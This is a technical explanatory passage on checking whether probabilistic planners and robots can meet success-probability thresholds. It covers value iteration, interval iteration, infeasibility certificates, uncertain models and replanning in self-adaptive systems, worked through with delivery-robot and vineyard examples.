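A planner that assigns a finite penalty to failure can miss a feasible success threshold. Suppose the delivery robot's cost is the units of charge it spends on delivery attempts, plus a penalty D if it fails to deliver. Trying the lift twice uses 2.2 units on average and fails with probability 0.01. Trying the lift and then the ramp uses 2.3 units on average and fails with probability 0.005. The second policy has the lower expected cost only if D is above 20. With a penalty of 10, the planner would choose two lift attempts, which succeed with probability 0.99. If the threshold were 0.995, a checking tool would reject that plan, and the robot might conclude that no acceptable plan exists, even though trying the lift and then the ramp would meet the threshold.

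To determine whether any plan can meet the required success probability, the planner has to find the maximum probability of reaching the goal, a problem known as MaxProb. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) describes how to express this problem in terms of costs. A step into the goal costs −1, and every other step costs 0. The lowest expected total cost from a state s is then −P\*(s), where P\*(s) is the maximum probability of reaching the goal from s. The states where this cost is 0 are the dead ends.

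In *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016) found too little research on MaxProb algorithms to tell which worked best. They compared a large family of search algorithms on more than 1,000 problems adapted from planning competitions, resource-limited planning and simulated attacks on computer networks. Some of the algorithms used heuristics from classical planning to recognise and prune dead ends.

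### When the computation stops too early

Many systems can wait, repeat an action or return to an earlier state. The success probabilities of their states can then depend on one another in a circle, so the calculation can't start at an empty battery and work backward. The usual method is *value iteration*. The program assigns 1 to goal states and 0 to all others, then repeatedly applies the third rule to every state that is neither a goal nor a dead end. After k rounds, each state's number is the highest probability of reaching the goal from there within k steps.

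The numbers rise towards the true values but may never reach them, so the program needs a rule for when to stop. It typically stops once no number changes by more than a small amount, such as one in a million, but the numbers may still be far from the true values.

Suppose a mains-powered robot is waiting outside a locked door. Each second, the probability that someone opens the door is 3 in 10 million, and the probability that someone permanently switches the robot off is 1 in 10 million. One of these will eventually happen, and the door is three times as likely to open before the robot is switched off, so the robot gets in with probability 0.75. After one round of value iteration, the estimated probability is 0.0000003. This differs from the initial estimate of 0 by less than one in a million, so the program stops and reports a success probability of almost zero.

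*Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) reports the same thing happening with established tools on a small MDP. The best achievable probability was 0.75, but the model checkers PRISM and Storm both returned 0.7248 when the stopping rule was set to one in a million. A system relying on that result would have wrongly rejected a threshold of 0.74 as infeasible. Setting the rule to one in a hundred million gave 0.7497, but neither run indicated how large its error was.

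Value iteration approaches the true probability from below, so apart from rounding errors it can make a feasible success threshold look infeasible but not the reverse. For requirements that limit the probability of something bad, such as a collision, the same underestimate is more dangerous because it makes the system look safer than it is.

*Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) reports that the result is within the intended error in most case studies. But *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) points out that until a few years earlier nobody knew a stopping rule that guaranteed this, so no model checker used one.

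An achievable threshold can also appear infeasible if the model checker's precision is too loose. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a children's game in which players must pick 16 pieces of fruit before a raven takes five steps to the orchard. A die decides most moves, and the players choose only when it shows a basket. With the best choices, they win with probability 0.6314. When Volk and colleagues loosened Storm's precision from one in a million to 0.1, it returned 0.5815, so a threshold of 0.6 would have appeared infeasible.

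The delivery robot avoids this problem because every action uses charge. It can therefore never return to an earlier state, and value iteration reaches the final values after a few rounds. The same is true of any problem in which every action uses up part of a limited budget.

### Bounding the value from both sides

*Interval iteration*, which Quatmann and Katoen credit to Haddad and Monmege, runs value iteration twice. One run starts too low, assigning 0 to every state whose value is unknown, and the other starts too high, assigning 1 to those states. A state's true value always lies between its two computed values, so the error is at most the gap between them.

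For the robot at the locked door, the lower bound on the success probability after one round is 0.0000003 and the upper bound is 0.9999999. These bounds rule out almost nothing, so the program continues. It takes about 33 million rounds to bring them within two millionths of each other. PRISM and Storm needed roughly 300,000 rounds on Quatmann and Katoen's small example.

A planner that only has to determine whether a threshold is feasible can often stop much sooner. The threshold θ is feasible if the lower bound at the start state reaches θ, and infeasible if the upper bound falls below it. In the locked-door example, about 4 million rounds are enough to rule out a threshold of 0.8. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet, in *Revisiting Goal Probability Analysis in Probabilistic Planning*, use the same idea to end a search early.

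The upper number can stay too high if the system can move among the same states for ever. For example, a robot might be able to drive between a lobby and a corridor without using any charge. If both places start with an upper number of 1, the lobby's number stays at 1 because the robot can drive to the corridor, and the corridor's stays at 1 because the robot can drive back. This happens even if every attempt to deliver from either place is risky. The three rules therefore allow several solutions in such cases, and the smallest solution gives the true values. To avoid this problem, tools first merge each group of states in which the system could circulate for ever into a single state, keeping only the actions that lead out of the group.

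Such circles are also one reason planning methods do not carry over easily to model checking. *Bridging the Gap Between Probabilistic Model Checking And Planning* notes that most public model-checking benchmarks violate the assumptions of the stochastic shortest path problem.

Quatmann and Katoen's method needs no starting guess for the upper bound. It computes the probability of reaching the goal within k steps and the probability that the outcome is still open after k steps, then derives both bounds from these. In their experiments, it was about 20% faster than interval iteration on average.

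If the threshold equals the best achievable probability, the bounds may never show whether it is feasible. In the locked-door example with a threshold of 0.75, the lower bound always stays below 0.75 and the upper bound always stays above it. Solving the equation for the robot's value directly in exact arithmetic gives 3/4, so the threshold is feasible.

Rounding causes a similar difficulty. With 6 units of charge, the delivery robot's highest success probability is exactly 999/1000. Ordinary computer arithmetic stores 0.9 as a binary approximation, so the computed result could fall just above or below a threshold of 0.999. Exact fractions avoid this, but they can grow very long in large models, so most tools do not use them by default.

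Arya and colleagues combine these methods when their system checks a controller. PRISM first uses interval iteration to compute bounds to within one in a billion. If the threshold falls between the bounds, or the bounds do not converge, Storm tries Quatmann and Katoen's method and then, if necessary, exact arithmetic. A check that takes longer than 15 minutes counts as a failure to verify, so some rejected controllers may meet the threshold.

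### Proving that a threshold is infeasible

Proving that a threshold is infeasible, like proving that a goal is unreachable, means ruling out every policy. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, define a certificate that does this. It assigns each state s a number x(s) between 0 and 1 that meets two conditions:

- Every goal state has the number 1.
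- In every other state, no action leads to a weighted average above x(s).

It follows that P\*(s) ≤ x(s) in every state. Whatever the robot does, the average value of x after a step is no higher than its value before the step. Since x is 1 in every goal state, the robot's chance of ending up in one is at most the value of x in the state where it started.

The following numbers form a certificate that the delivery robot cannot meet a threshold of 0.999 with 5 units of charge. "Upstairs" gets 1, "lobby, 5 units" gets 0.998, "lobby, 3 units" gets 0.97, and every other state the robot can reach gets 0. With 3 units, the lift gives an average of 0.9 and the ramp 0.95, both below 0.97. With 5 units, the lift gives 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.997 and the ramp 0.95, both below 0.998. Going home gives 0. The certificate is therefore valid, and the robot's chance of success is at most 0.998. The proof works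 even though the two lobby numbers are slightly higher than the true values of 0.995 and 0.95.

If the certificate assigns the number 0 to the start state, it proves that the goal is unreachable. No action can lead from a state numbered 0 to one with a higher number, so the states numbered 0 form an inductive set of the kind that certifies unsolvability in classical planning.

The same inequalities can also be used to compute P\*. Volk and colleagues write them as a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Solving it with the dead ends fixed at 0 gives the smallest numbers that satisfy every inequality, which are the best achievable probabilities.

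With exact arithmetic, the upper numbers from interval iteration form a valid certificate after every round. Rounding often invalidates them, because the checker tests the inequalities with exact fractions and a tiny error can violate one. Chatterjee and colleagues reduced the problem by always rounding upper numbers up and lower numbers down. They also moved each number only part of the way to its new value, which makes the numbers less sensitive to rounding.

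They tested this version of interval iteration and an exact method on 447 problems, with a limit of 15 minutes per run. At least one of the two methods produced valid certificates for 396 problems. The exact method usually took at most twice as long with certificates as without them. Their checker, which they proved correct in Isabelle, usually finished within 30 seconds on models with up to about a million states. The certificates also helped them find bugs in their additions to Storm.

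### Requirements that conflict only together

Suppose the delivery robot's owner requires it to deliver with probability at least 0.995 and to get stuck on the ramp with probability at most 0.001. With 5 units of charge, the robot can meet either requirement but not both. Trying the lift and then the ramp delivers with probability 0.995, but the robot gets stuck with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Trying the lift twice never gets it stuck but delivers with probability only 0.99.

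The robot can also choose at random. If, after a failed lift attempt, it takes the ramp with probability 0.2 and tries the lift again with probability 0.8, it gets stuck with probability exactly 0.001 and delivers with probability 0.991. This is better than trying the lift twice but still short of 0.995.

No policy does better under that limit. We can show this by scoring each policy as its probability of delivering minus its probability of getting stuck, and computing the best score in the same way as P\*. With 3 units, the lift scores 0.9 and the ramp scores 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. With 5 units, the lift scores 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 and the ramp again scores 0.9. The highest possible score is therefore 0.99, but meeting both of the owner's requirements would take a score of at least 0.995 − 0.001 = 0.994, so they are jointly infeasible. If the robot may get stuck with probability at most 0.001,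 it can deliver with probability at most 0.99 + 0.001 = 0.991.

The *Pareto front* is the set of combinations of delivery and stuck probabilities that no policy can improve in one respect without worsening the other. For this robot, the front is a straight line. At one end, the robot delivers with probability 0.99 and never gets stuck. At the other, it delivers with probability 0.995 and gets stuck with probability 0.005. The robot can achieve any point in between by randomising. An owner who sees the front can decide which requirement to relax, or buy a bigger battery. With a 6-unit battery, the robot can make three lift attempts, which give it a 0.999 probability of delivering without using the ramp.

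Tools can find the front by weighting the requirements differently and solving an ordinary optimisation problem for each weighting, as we did with the score. Each solution adds a point to the front and rules out everything beyond a line through that point. A front can cover more than two measures, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues reproduce one for a mobile robot that trades off avoiding collisions, reaching its target and saving energy.

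Comparing the best policy for each requirement is not enough to show that the requirements conflict. In the orchard game, Volk and colleagues found that the policy most likely to win picks all the cherries with probability 0.77, while a policy that concentrates on cherries picks them all with probability 0.91. If the requirements were a 0.6 chance of winning and a 0.8 chance of picking all the cherries, the policy most likely to win would fail the second. A compromise between the two policies might still meet both requirements, and the only way to find out is to check them together.

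A system may be unable to use a suitable policy even when a joint check shows that one exists. On the grid maps that Arya and colleagues tested, a robot had to meet several requirements at once. PRISM showed that a suitable policy existed for every map on which the system had failed to find one. However, PRISM only exports policies for single requirements, so the system could not use these policies as a fallback.

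### What the plan is allowed to depend on

P\* is the highest success probability of any policy in the model, but a real controller may not be able to carry out every policy. The owner might also reasonably object to a robot that decides at random whether to risk the ramp. Without random choices, the best delivery probability under the 0.001 limit falls from 0.991 to 0.99.

Whether a threshold is feasible also depends on what the robot knows about its own state. Its best policy takes the lift with 5 units of charge and the ramp with 3. If its battery gauge is broken and it keeps no record of earlier attempts, it has to make the same choice every time it is in the lobby. Always taking the lift succeeds with probability 0.99, and always taking the ramp with 0.95. The robot therefore can't meet a threshold of 0.995, although it could with a working gauge.

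*A Probabilistic Model of Action for Least-Commitment Planning with Information Gathering* (Draper, Hanks and Weld, 2013), first presented in 1994, is an early paper on planning with unreliable sensors. It describes a factory robot that has to paint a widget, ship it if it is sound or reject it if it is flawed, and then notify its supervisor. The required success probability is 0.8. The robot cannot see flaws directly, but it knows that 30% of widgets are flawed and that every flawed widget starts out with a visible blemish. Painting works 95% of the time and covers up any blemish.

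A planner that cannot use sensors has to commit to shipping or rejecting the widget. Its best plan is to paint the widget, ship it and notify the supervisor, which succeeds if the widget is sound and the painting works. The probability of success is 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. Repeated painting can raise this toward 0.7 but not above it, because 30% of widgets should not be shipped. A threshold of 0.8 is therefore infeasible for this planner.

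The robot also has an inspection sensor that detects a blemish 90% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. Draper and colleagues' planner, C-BURIDAN, found a plan in which the robot inspects the widget, paints it, and then ships or rejects it depending on the sensor's report. The report is wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so the plan succeeds with probability 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.9215, well above the threshold. The robot has to inspect the widget before painting it because an inspection afterward reveals nothing about flaws.

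The blind version of this problem also has no best plan. Each extra coat of paint helps slightly, so the success probability gets arbitrarily close to 0.7 but never reaches it. A threshold of exactly 0.7 is therefore infeasible, although every lower one is feasible. This cannot happen in a finite MDP when the policy can respond to every state, because the robot could keep painting until the paint took.

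Observation does not always help. Onder, Whelan and Li (2011), in *Engineering a Conformant Probabilistic Planner*, give the example of a student who needs one letter of recommendation by a deadline, when each professor sends a letter on time with probability 0.8. By the time the student discovers that a letter has not arrived, it is too late to ask anyone else, so the only way to improve the odds is to ask several professors at the start. Asking two gives a success probability of 0.96 and asking three gives 0.992, so a student who may ask only two cannot meet a threshold of 0.99.

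A model in which the robot sees everything therefore gives an upper limit on the success probability of a robot with poorer sensors. A threshold that is infeasible in that model is also infeasible for the real robot, but the real robot may be unable to meet a threshold that is feasible in the model. Volk and colleagues measured the difference in a version of the orchard game in which somebody secretly steals fruit before the start. Players who can see the trees win with probability 0.666 and those who can't win with probability 0.660, so a threshold of 0.663 is feasible only for players who can see the trees.

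The second figure is much harder to compute. A model in which the system sees only part of the state is called a *partially observable* MDP, and the best choice in it may depend on everything the system has observed so far. No algorithm can decide for every such model whether a threshold is feasible, so tools compute upper and lower bounds on the figure. In the orchard game the bounds agreed to five decimal places, but in other models they may stay far apart, and they don't show whether a threshold between them is feasible.

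## What if the success probabilities are themselves uncertain?

When a model checker finds that a threshold is infeasible, the result holds only for the probabilities in the model, which are estimates. The delivery robot's 0.9 success probability for the lift might come from a log of 100 attempts, 90 of which worked. The Wilson method, a standard way of allowing for chance, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.826 to 0.945 for that log. If we calculated intervals this way from many such logs, about 95% of them would contain the lift's true success rate.

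Suppose the ramp is closed and the robot has 5 units of charge, so its best plan is to try the lift up to twice. The plan succeeds with probability 1 − 0.174² = 0.970 at the low end of the interval and 1 − 0.055² = 0.997 at the high end. A planner that used only the figure of 0.9 would calculate exactly 0.99 and conclude that the plan meets a threshold of 0.99. After one more failure in the log, it would calculate 0.988 and conclude that the plan misses the threshold.

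### Three verdicts

An *interval Markov decision process* gives each outcome of an action a lower and an upper bound instead of a single probability. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) requires the lower bounds for an action to add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1, so that at least one valid probability distribution fits between them. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) covers the more general *robust Markov decision process*, in which the modeller can specify any set of candidate probabilities, including sets in which one probability depends on another.

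These models allow three verdicts on a threshold:

- **Met for every value:** one policy meets the threshold whichever values in the range are the true ones.
- **Met for none:** no policy meets the threshold, even with the most favourable values.
- **Undecided:** the threshold is feasible for some values in the range and infeasible for others.

With the ramp closed, the robot meets a threshold of 0.96 for every value in the interval and a threshold of 0.998 for none of them. A threshold of 0.99 is undecided, because meeting it depends on whether the lift works at least 90% of the time.

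According to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), PRISM can calculate both the worst-case and the best-case probability of reaching a goal. To find the worst case, it runs value iteration with one change. Each time it averages over the outcomes of an action, it first picks the least favourable probabilities that the bounds allow. For the lift, the lower bounds are 0.826 for success and 0.055 for failure, which leaves 0.119 to assign. PRISM assigns this to the worst outcome first, which raises the probability of failure to 0.174.

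Planning for the worst case can change which policy is best. Suppose the ramp reopens, but the robot has tried it only 20 times and succeeded 19 times. The estimated success probability is still 0.95, but the interval runs from 0.764 to 0.991. After a failed lift attempt, a robot planning with the single estimates would take the ramp, while one planning for the worst case would try the lift again, because the lift's lower bound of 0.826 is higher than the ramp's 0.764.

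Intervals with a lower bound of exactly zero need separate treatment. Suppose nobody can switch off the robot in the locked-door example. If the chance that someone opens the door is at least one in a billion each second, the robot eventually gets in with probability 1. If the interval starts at zero, the door may never open, so the guaranteed probability of getting in is 0. Bahmani and colleagues call models without such intervals stable and show that they can be analysed with much the same methods as ordinary MDPs, even for complicated requirements about the order of events. Other models need the methods used for games against an opponent.

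Interval models can also be too pessimistic, because they let every probability take its worst value at once. If a cleaning trolley always blocks exactly one of two corridors, an interval model still includes the case where both are blocked. A robust MDP can describe the two real cases separately, but Suilen and colleagues note that even evaluating a given policy is generally NP-hard with such dependencies, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every model.

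### What to do when the verdict is undecided

When the data don't show whether a system meets its threshold, more data are needed before anyone relaxes the threshold. *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a web server that must handle at least 92% of requests successfully, when the data only place its success rate between 76% and 98%. The paper's tool, VERACITY, runs further tests on individual components until the interval no longer contains the threshold. It chooses which components to test by how strongly each affects the result and how much each test costs.

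More data will not always show within a reasonable time whether the lift meets the 0.9 threshold. If its observed success rate stayed at 0.92, it would take about 865 attempts to bring the whole interval above 0.9. If the true rate is exactly 0.9, the interval will keep shrinking around the threshold without settling the question.

Instead of testing further, the robot's owner could give it 6 units of charge, enough to try the lift three times. Even at the low end of the interval, the probability that one of the tries succeeds is at least 0.994, which meets the 0.99 threshold.

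More data may not reduce uncertainty that comes from the model itself. *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression* (Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues, 2022) uses noisy measurements to learn how a system moves, then divides the space it moves through into regions. It sorts starting positions into those that certainly, possibly and never satisfy a requirement. Its probability intervals allow for both the learning error and the coarseness of the regions, so a finer division may settle some cases that extra measurements would not.

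Until the question is settled, the choice depends on which mistake would be worse. If the threshold protects people, the robot should treat "undecided" as "not met". If the worst outcome is a late parcel, the robot can reasonably make the delivery and log the result. Either way, it should report the interval with its decision.

### Learning during the mission

A robot that keeps collecting data can update its intervals as it works. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for robots that operate beyond human reach, such as underwater vehicles that inspect pipelines. The method starts with a range for each probability and a range for the weight of that prior estimate, expressed as a number of imaginary past trials. It then averages new results with the prior estimate.

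Suppose the delivery robot initially estimates that the lift works with probability 0.85 to 0.95, and gives this estimate the weight of 50 to 200 past attempts. A plan that allows two attempts then succeeds with probability at least 1 − 0.15² = 0.9775, which meets a threshold of 0.97. The next day, the lift works in only 5 of 10 attempts. The new lower bound is (50 × 0.85 + 5) / 60 = 0.79, and the new upper bound is (200 × 0.95 + 5) / 210 = 0.93. The plan's guaranteed success probability falls to 0.957, so the plan is no longer acceptable, although its best-case probability is still above the threshold.

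The interval has also widened, from 0.10 to about 0.14, despite the extra data. Zhao and colleagues designed the method to do this when observations conflict with prior estimates. If the lift had worked in 9 of the 10 attempts, the interval would have narrowed slightly. Zhao and colleagues argue that conflicts in several probabilities at once could reveal an underlying problem, such as a vehicle having entered muddy water without its sensors detecting it.

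Catastrophic failures need a different method. Engineers would normally redesign a robot after the first one, making the old data obsolete, so the available data contain no such failures and ordinary estimates can be far too optimistic. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor makes only a limited judgement, such as 90% confidence that the failure cannot happen at all, and the method uses the least favourable distribution for the remaining 10%. After n safe visits to a hazardous state, the least favourable failure probability is roughly 1/(n + 1), which is high enough to matter but low enough that the failure could plausibly not have occurred yet. With 90% confidence and 1,000 safe visits, the estimated probability of failure is at most about 4 in 100,000 per visit.

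Zhao and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated underwater vehicle that finds and turns valves. After 49 missions, they estimated that the next would succeed with probability between 0.857 and 0.961, so they could not have told whether it met a threshold of 0.9. They estimated the probability of one catastrophic failure at 3.2 in 100,000, while the true value they had set in the simulation was 1 in 100,000.

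*Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) describes a later simulation, in which an underwater vehicle cleans the mooring chains of floating wind turbines. Each plan had to keep the probability of a catastrophic failure at or below 5% and the expected energy use within what remained in the battery. Before the vehicle first tried to clean the third chain, all eight plans under consideration met both requirements, and it chose the one that cleaned the most chains. The attempt failed, and a new check ruled out that plan. After a second failure only five plans were left, and the third attempt succeeded. The options shrank partly because the failures lowered the estimated reliability of cleaning and partly because they used up energy. If no plan had been left, the vehicle would have skipped the chain.

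### Conditions outside the design

These methods update probabilities for events that the designers listed in advance. A system may also leave its *operational design domain*, the conditions in which its designers intended it to work safely. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVE, a method for this case, and tests it on a simulated autonomous ship sailing among crewed vessels.

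Before deployment, SAVE builds a model of how the ship moves from one traffic situation to another, or into a failure. During operation, it updates the probabilities and checks the requirements again. If the current situation violates a requirement, SAVE finds the situation that misses its requirement by the largest margin and blocks it, changing the model so that the ship stops there. It then repeats the check. In the experiments, SAVE could block up to four situations, and blocking one corresponded to an emergency stop.

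SAVE removed all violations in 14 of 20 test variants, whereas a fixed controller violated the requirements in every variant. But the requirements were so lax that a controller could meet them and still be very dangerous. Over the next 50 situations, the probability of having too little time to avoid a collision had to be below 0.99, and the probability of a near-collision below 0.95. The researchers also represented unforeseen conditions by randomly changing the probabilities in the model, so the results give little indication of how SAVE would handle a kind of situation that is missing from its model.

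### Thresholds that nobody can demonstrate

A system may meet a threshold without anyone being able to show that it does. Suppose the owner wants 95% confidence, from test deliveries alone, that the robot delivers with probability above 0.99. If the true probability were only 0.99, the robot would complete n deliveries without a failure with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. The owner therefore needs 299 failure-free deliveries, or 473 deliveries in total if one fails. A threshold of 0.999 takes 2,995 failure-free deliveries, or about five months at 20 a day, and the result holds only if the lift, the software and the building stay the same.

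A model can reduce the testing needed to show that a plan is reliable, but only if its assumptions hold. With 6 units of charge and three lift attempts, the robot reaches a success probability of 0.999 if the lift works 90% of the time. A run of 29 successful attempts is enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the lift works at least that often. Both figures assume that the attempts fail independently. If half of the lift's failures come from a door that jams and stays jammed, 5% of deliveries fail however often the robot tries.

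These difficulties are much greater for software that controls aircraft. Two papers from 1993 argue that testing cannot demonstrate the reliability such software requires. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement is not absurdly strict. They calculate that, for an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An even chance of lasting a billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing, which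 is more than 100,000 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach a similar conclusion. If the probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour flight, a single test unit would run for more than a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 units, the first failure would still take 114 years. They accept that testing could work for a system that receives very few inputs and can be tested much faster than it operates, but flight controls handle at least ten inputs a second.

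Engineers can combine several programs, written by separate teams, and take a majority vote on their outputs. If each of three programs independently fails on one input in a million, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. As with the lift, this calculation depends on independence. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A reasonable amount of testing cannot establish independence at the reliability levels aircraft need. If joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will probably reveal none, even though the system is hundreds of times less reliable than the independence calculation suggests.

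### Prior evidence and simpler designs

One reply is that assessors rarely start with no opinion, because they know how a system was designed and how similar systems have performed. Under conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence that a failure is impossible needs about one twenty-fifth as many failure-free trials to reach a given estimate as one who starts by treating all failure probabilities as equally likely. But reaching an estimated failure probability of one in a billion would still take about 41 million trials, and the assessor has to justify the 90% confidence. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that a development team's record can support such confidence. By their calculation, a team that has succeeded in ten out of ten projects still has a one in twelve chance of falling short on the next.

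In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, he argues, merely following a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

Another response is to pair a complex main system with a backup simple enough that it may contain no faults. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby developed this approach, which *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains. Suppose the main system fails on one demand in 1,000, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that the backup has a fault. Even if a faulty backup failed every time the main system did, the probability of both failing on a given demand would be at most one in a million. Supporting that figure by testing the whole system would require about three million trials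 without a failure.

This calculation does not require the two parts to fail independently, because the backup either has a fault or does not, whatever happens on a particular demand. However, an assessor who is unsure of both figures must consider whether they could be wrong for the same reason, such as a misunderstanding of what the system must do. The assessor also needs strong grounds for believing the backup has no faults. Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day provide such grounds for small, well-understood problems, if the formal description behind the proof is right.

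## What does a self-adapting system do when no verified plan is left?

When a change rules out a self-adapting system's current plan, the system normally looks for another. The vineyard system of Vázquez and colleagues does this in stages, trying less demanding remedies before more demanding ones. This works as long as an acceptable plan exists, but the published procedure doesn't specify what the robots and workers should do if there isn't one.

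### Ten tasks in a vineyard

The mission covers part of a vineyard in Portugal, which the model divides into nine locations. Two workers and two robots must complete ten tasks between them, and they can move only to neighbouring locations that are free. The table gives the probability that a single attempt at each kind of task succeeds.

| Task | Number of tasks | Worker | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
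| Harvesting grapes | 4 | 1.00 | cannot do it |
| Monitoring the vines | 3 | does not do it | 0.99 |
| Identifying grape varieties from photographs | 3 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

A worker may retry a task up to five times and a robot up to ten. Each task or move takes a number of units, which represent a worker's fatigue or a robot's battery use. Identifying vines takes a worker 5 units and a robot 1, but the robot is less reliable.

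The whole mission must succeed with probability at least 0.95. A separate *allocation threshold* applies to single attempts. It starts at 0.5, so the planner may give a task only to a worker or robot with at least a 0.5 chance of succeeding on the first try.

A conventional planner called ENHSP first works out who goes where and does what, with as little travel as possible and without considering the risk of failure. In its plan, one worker and one robot do all ten tasks. A genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best, then chooses how many retries to allow for each task, and PRISM checks the results. This produces about 40 verified plans, some of which require less effort while others are more likely to succeed.

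Without retries, ENHSP's plan would miss even the original threshold of 0.95. Six of its tasks can fail, each with probability 0.01 per attempt. With one attempt at each, the mission would succeed with probability 0.99⁶ = 0.941. Allowing one retry for one of these tasks raises this to 0.951.

### From keeping the plan to starting again

The system monitors four kinds of change during the mission: a task fails, the required mission probability changes, the allocation threshold changes, or somebody becomes better or worse at a task. Depending on the change, it has four possible responses, listed here from cheapest to most expensive:

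1. Keep the current plan, if it still meets the requirements.
2. Switch to a stored plan that agrees with everything done so far.
3. Keep the sequence of moves and tasks, but choose the retries again and verify the result.
4. Plan again from scratch.

Vázquez and colleagues demonstrated all four in one simulated run. At time 1, a worker tried to harvest grapes and failed. The system kept its current plan because it allowed a retry. The retry also failed, so the system switched to a stored plan that allowed a second retry, which worked. At time 4, the required mission probability fell to 0.8, which every stored plan met.

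By time 11 the same worker was getting tired, and the probability of identifying the vines at location 9 had fallen from 0.99 to 0.89. The system kept the route and verified a new choice of retries. At time 13, the allocation threshold rose to 0.9, so the planner could no longer give this worker the task. That invalidated every stored plan, because they all gave the task to that worker and differed only in their retries. The system planned again from scratch, and the mission continued.

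The model gives harvesting a success probability of 1.00, so verification did not account for the two harvest failures. The system recovered because its stored plans happened to include one with enough harvest retries, which carried no penalty in a model where harvesting never fails. A real system that observed two such failures in a row should revise the 1.00 probability as well as try again.

On a modest computer, ENHSP took 2.02 seconds on average to plan the vineyard mission, while choosing and verifying the retries took 128.1 seconds. Switching to a stored plan avoids both steps. Choosing the retries again for a full mission saves only the 2 seconds of planning, so it is almost as slow as starting over. With a larger genetic search, choosing and verifying the retries took nearly 14 minutes on a model of the same size. It typically took about four days when Vázquez and colleagues placed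 13 tasks at random locations.

### Where the vineyard system runs out of plans

After the allocation threshold rises to 0.9, both robots are still eligible to identify vines, with a success probability of 0.97, and so is the rested worker, with 0.99. A threshold of 0.98 would exclude the robots and leave only the rested worker. Above 0.99, nobody would be eligible, and the mission's goal would be unreachable because it requires every task to be completed.

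The cause would be the allocation threshold, which is a reliability setting, but the usual remedies for an infeasible reliability threshold would not help. Lowering the required mission probability would change nothing, because ENHSP could not produce a plan for PRISM to check, and longer searches would fail for the same reason. The system would have to trace the failure to the allocation threshold, or somebody might look for a blocked path instead.

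The allocation threshold can also exclude people who would almost certainly finish the job if allowed to retry. The tired worker succeeds with probability 0.89 on the first attempt, but this rises to 1 − 0.11² = 0.988 with one retry and 0.9987 with two. The threshold counts only the first attempt, so it is a poor measure of whether the task will get done, though there may be other good reasons not to give a tired worker more to do.

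Retries also determine whether a mission threshold such as 0.99 is too strict. Suppose a robot has to identify vines at three places, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.97. With one attempt at each place, the robot completes the mission with probability 0.97³ = 0.913, so a threshold of 0.99 is infeasible. One retry at each place raises this to (1 − 0.03²)³ = 0.997, which meets the threshold. In the full vineyard mission, one retry for each of the six tasks that can fail gives 0.9994. These figures assume that a retry is as likely to work as the first attempt, which is false if the robot's camera is broken.

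The two-step method can also miss an acceptable plan. One of the smaller test problems had three identification tasks, one worker, one robot and one retry per task. ENHSP assigned every task to the robot, and the genetic algorithm could adjust only the robot's retries. Checking the full model also found plans that used the worker, who would complete all three tasks with probability 0.9997. With a threshold of 0.999, the two-step method would have found no acceptable plan, even though giving the worker all three tasks would have met the threshold. The published steps do not include getting a different allocation from ENHSP when no choice of retries meets the threshold.

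The algorithm's last two lines generate a new set of plans from scratch and select one, with no branch for an empty set. If planning produces nothing, the outcome depends on how a programmer wrote the selection step. The program might crash, return nothing, or leave the agents following the old plan, which the system has just found unacceptable.

### Retain, switch, generate or defer

Arya and colleagues include an explicit failure result. Their system makes its decision before each *episode*, which is one complete run, such as a robot's trip through one building. A program called the adaptation manager goes through these options in order:

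1. Retain the current controller if PRISM verifies it for the new building.
2. Switch to a stored controller that PRISM verifies.
3. Have a language model write a new controller, and add it to the library if PRISM verifies it.
4. Defer the episode and record the failure.

In one example, the best stored controller visits two goals in the right order with probability 0.793, below the required 0.8. The manager therefore requests a new controller, which achieves 0.822.

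Arya and colleagues tested the manager on Pac-Man and on grid maps where a robot has to visit three goals in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. They repeated one set of grid episodes with three starting libraries.

| Test | Episodes | Served by the starting library | Served when the manager could add controllers | Deferred | Successful attempts to write a controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
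| Grid maps, library 1 | 36 | 31 | 34 | 2 | 3 of 5 |
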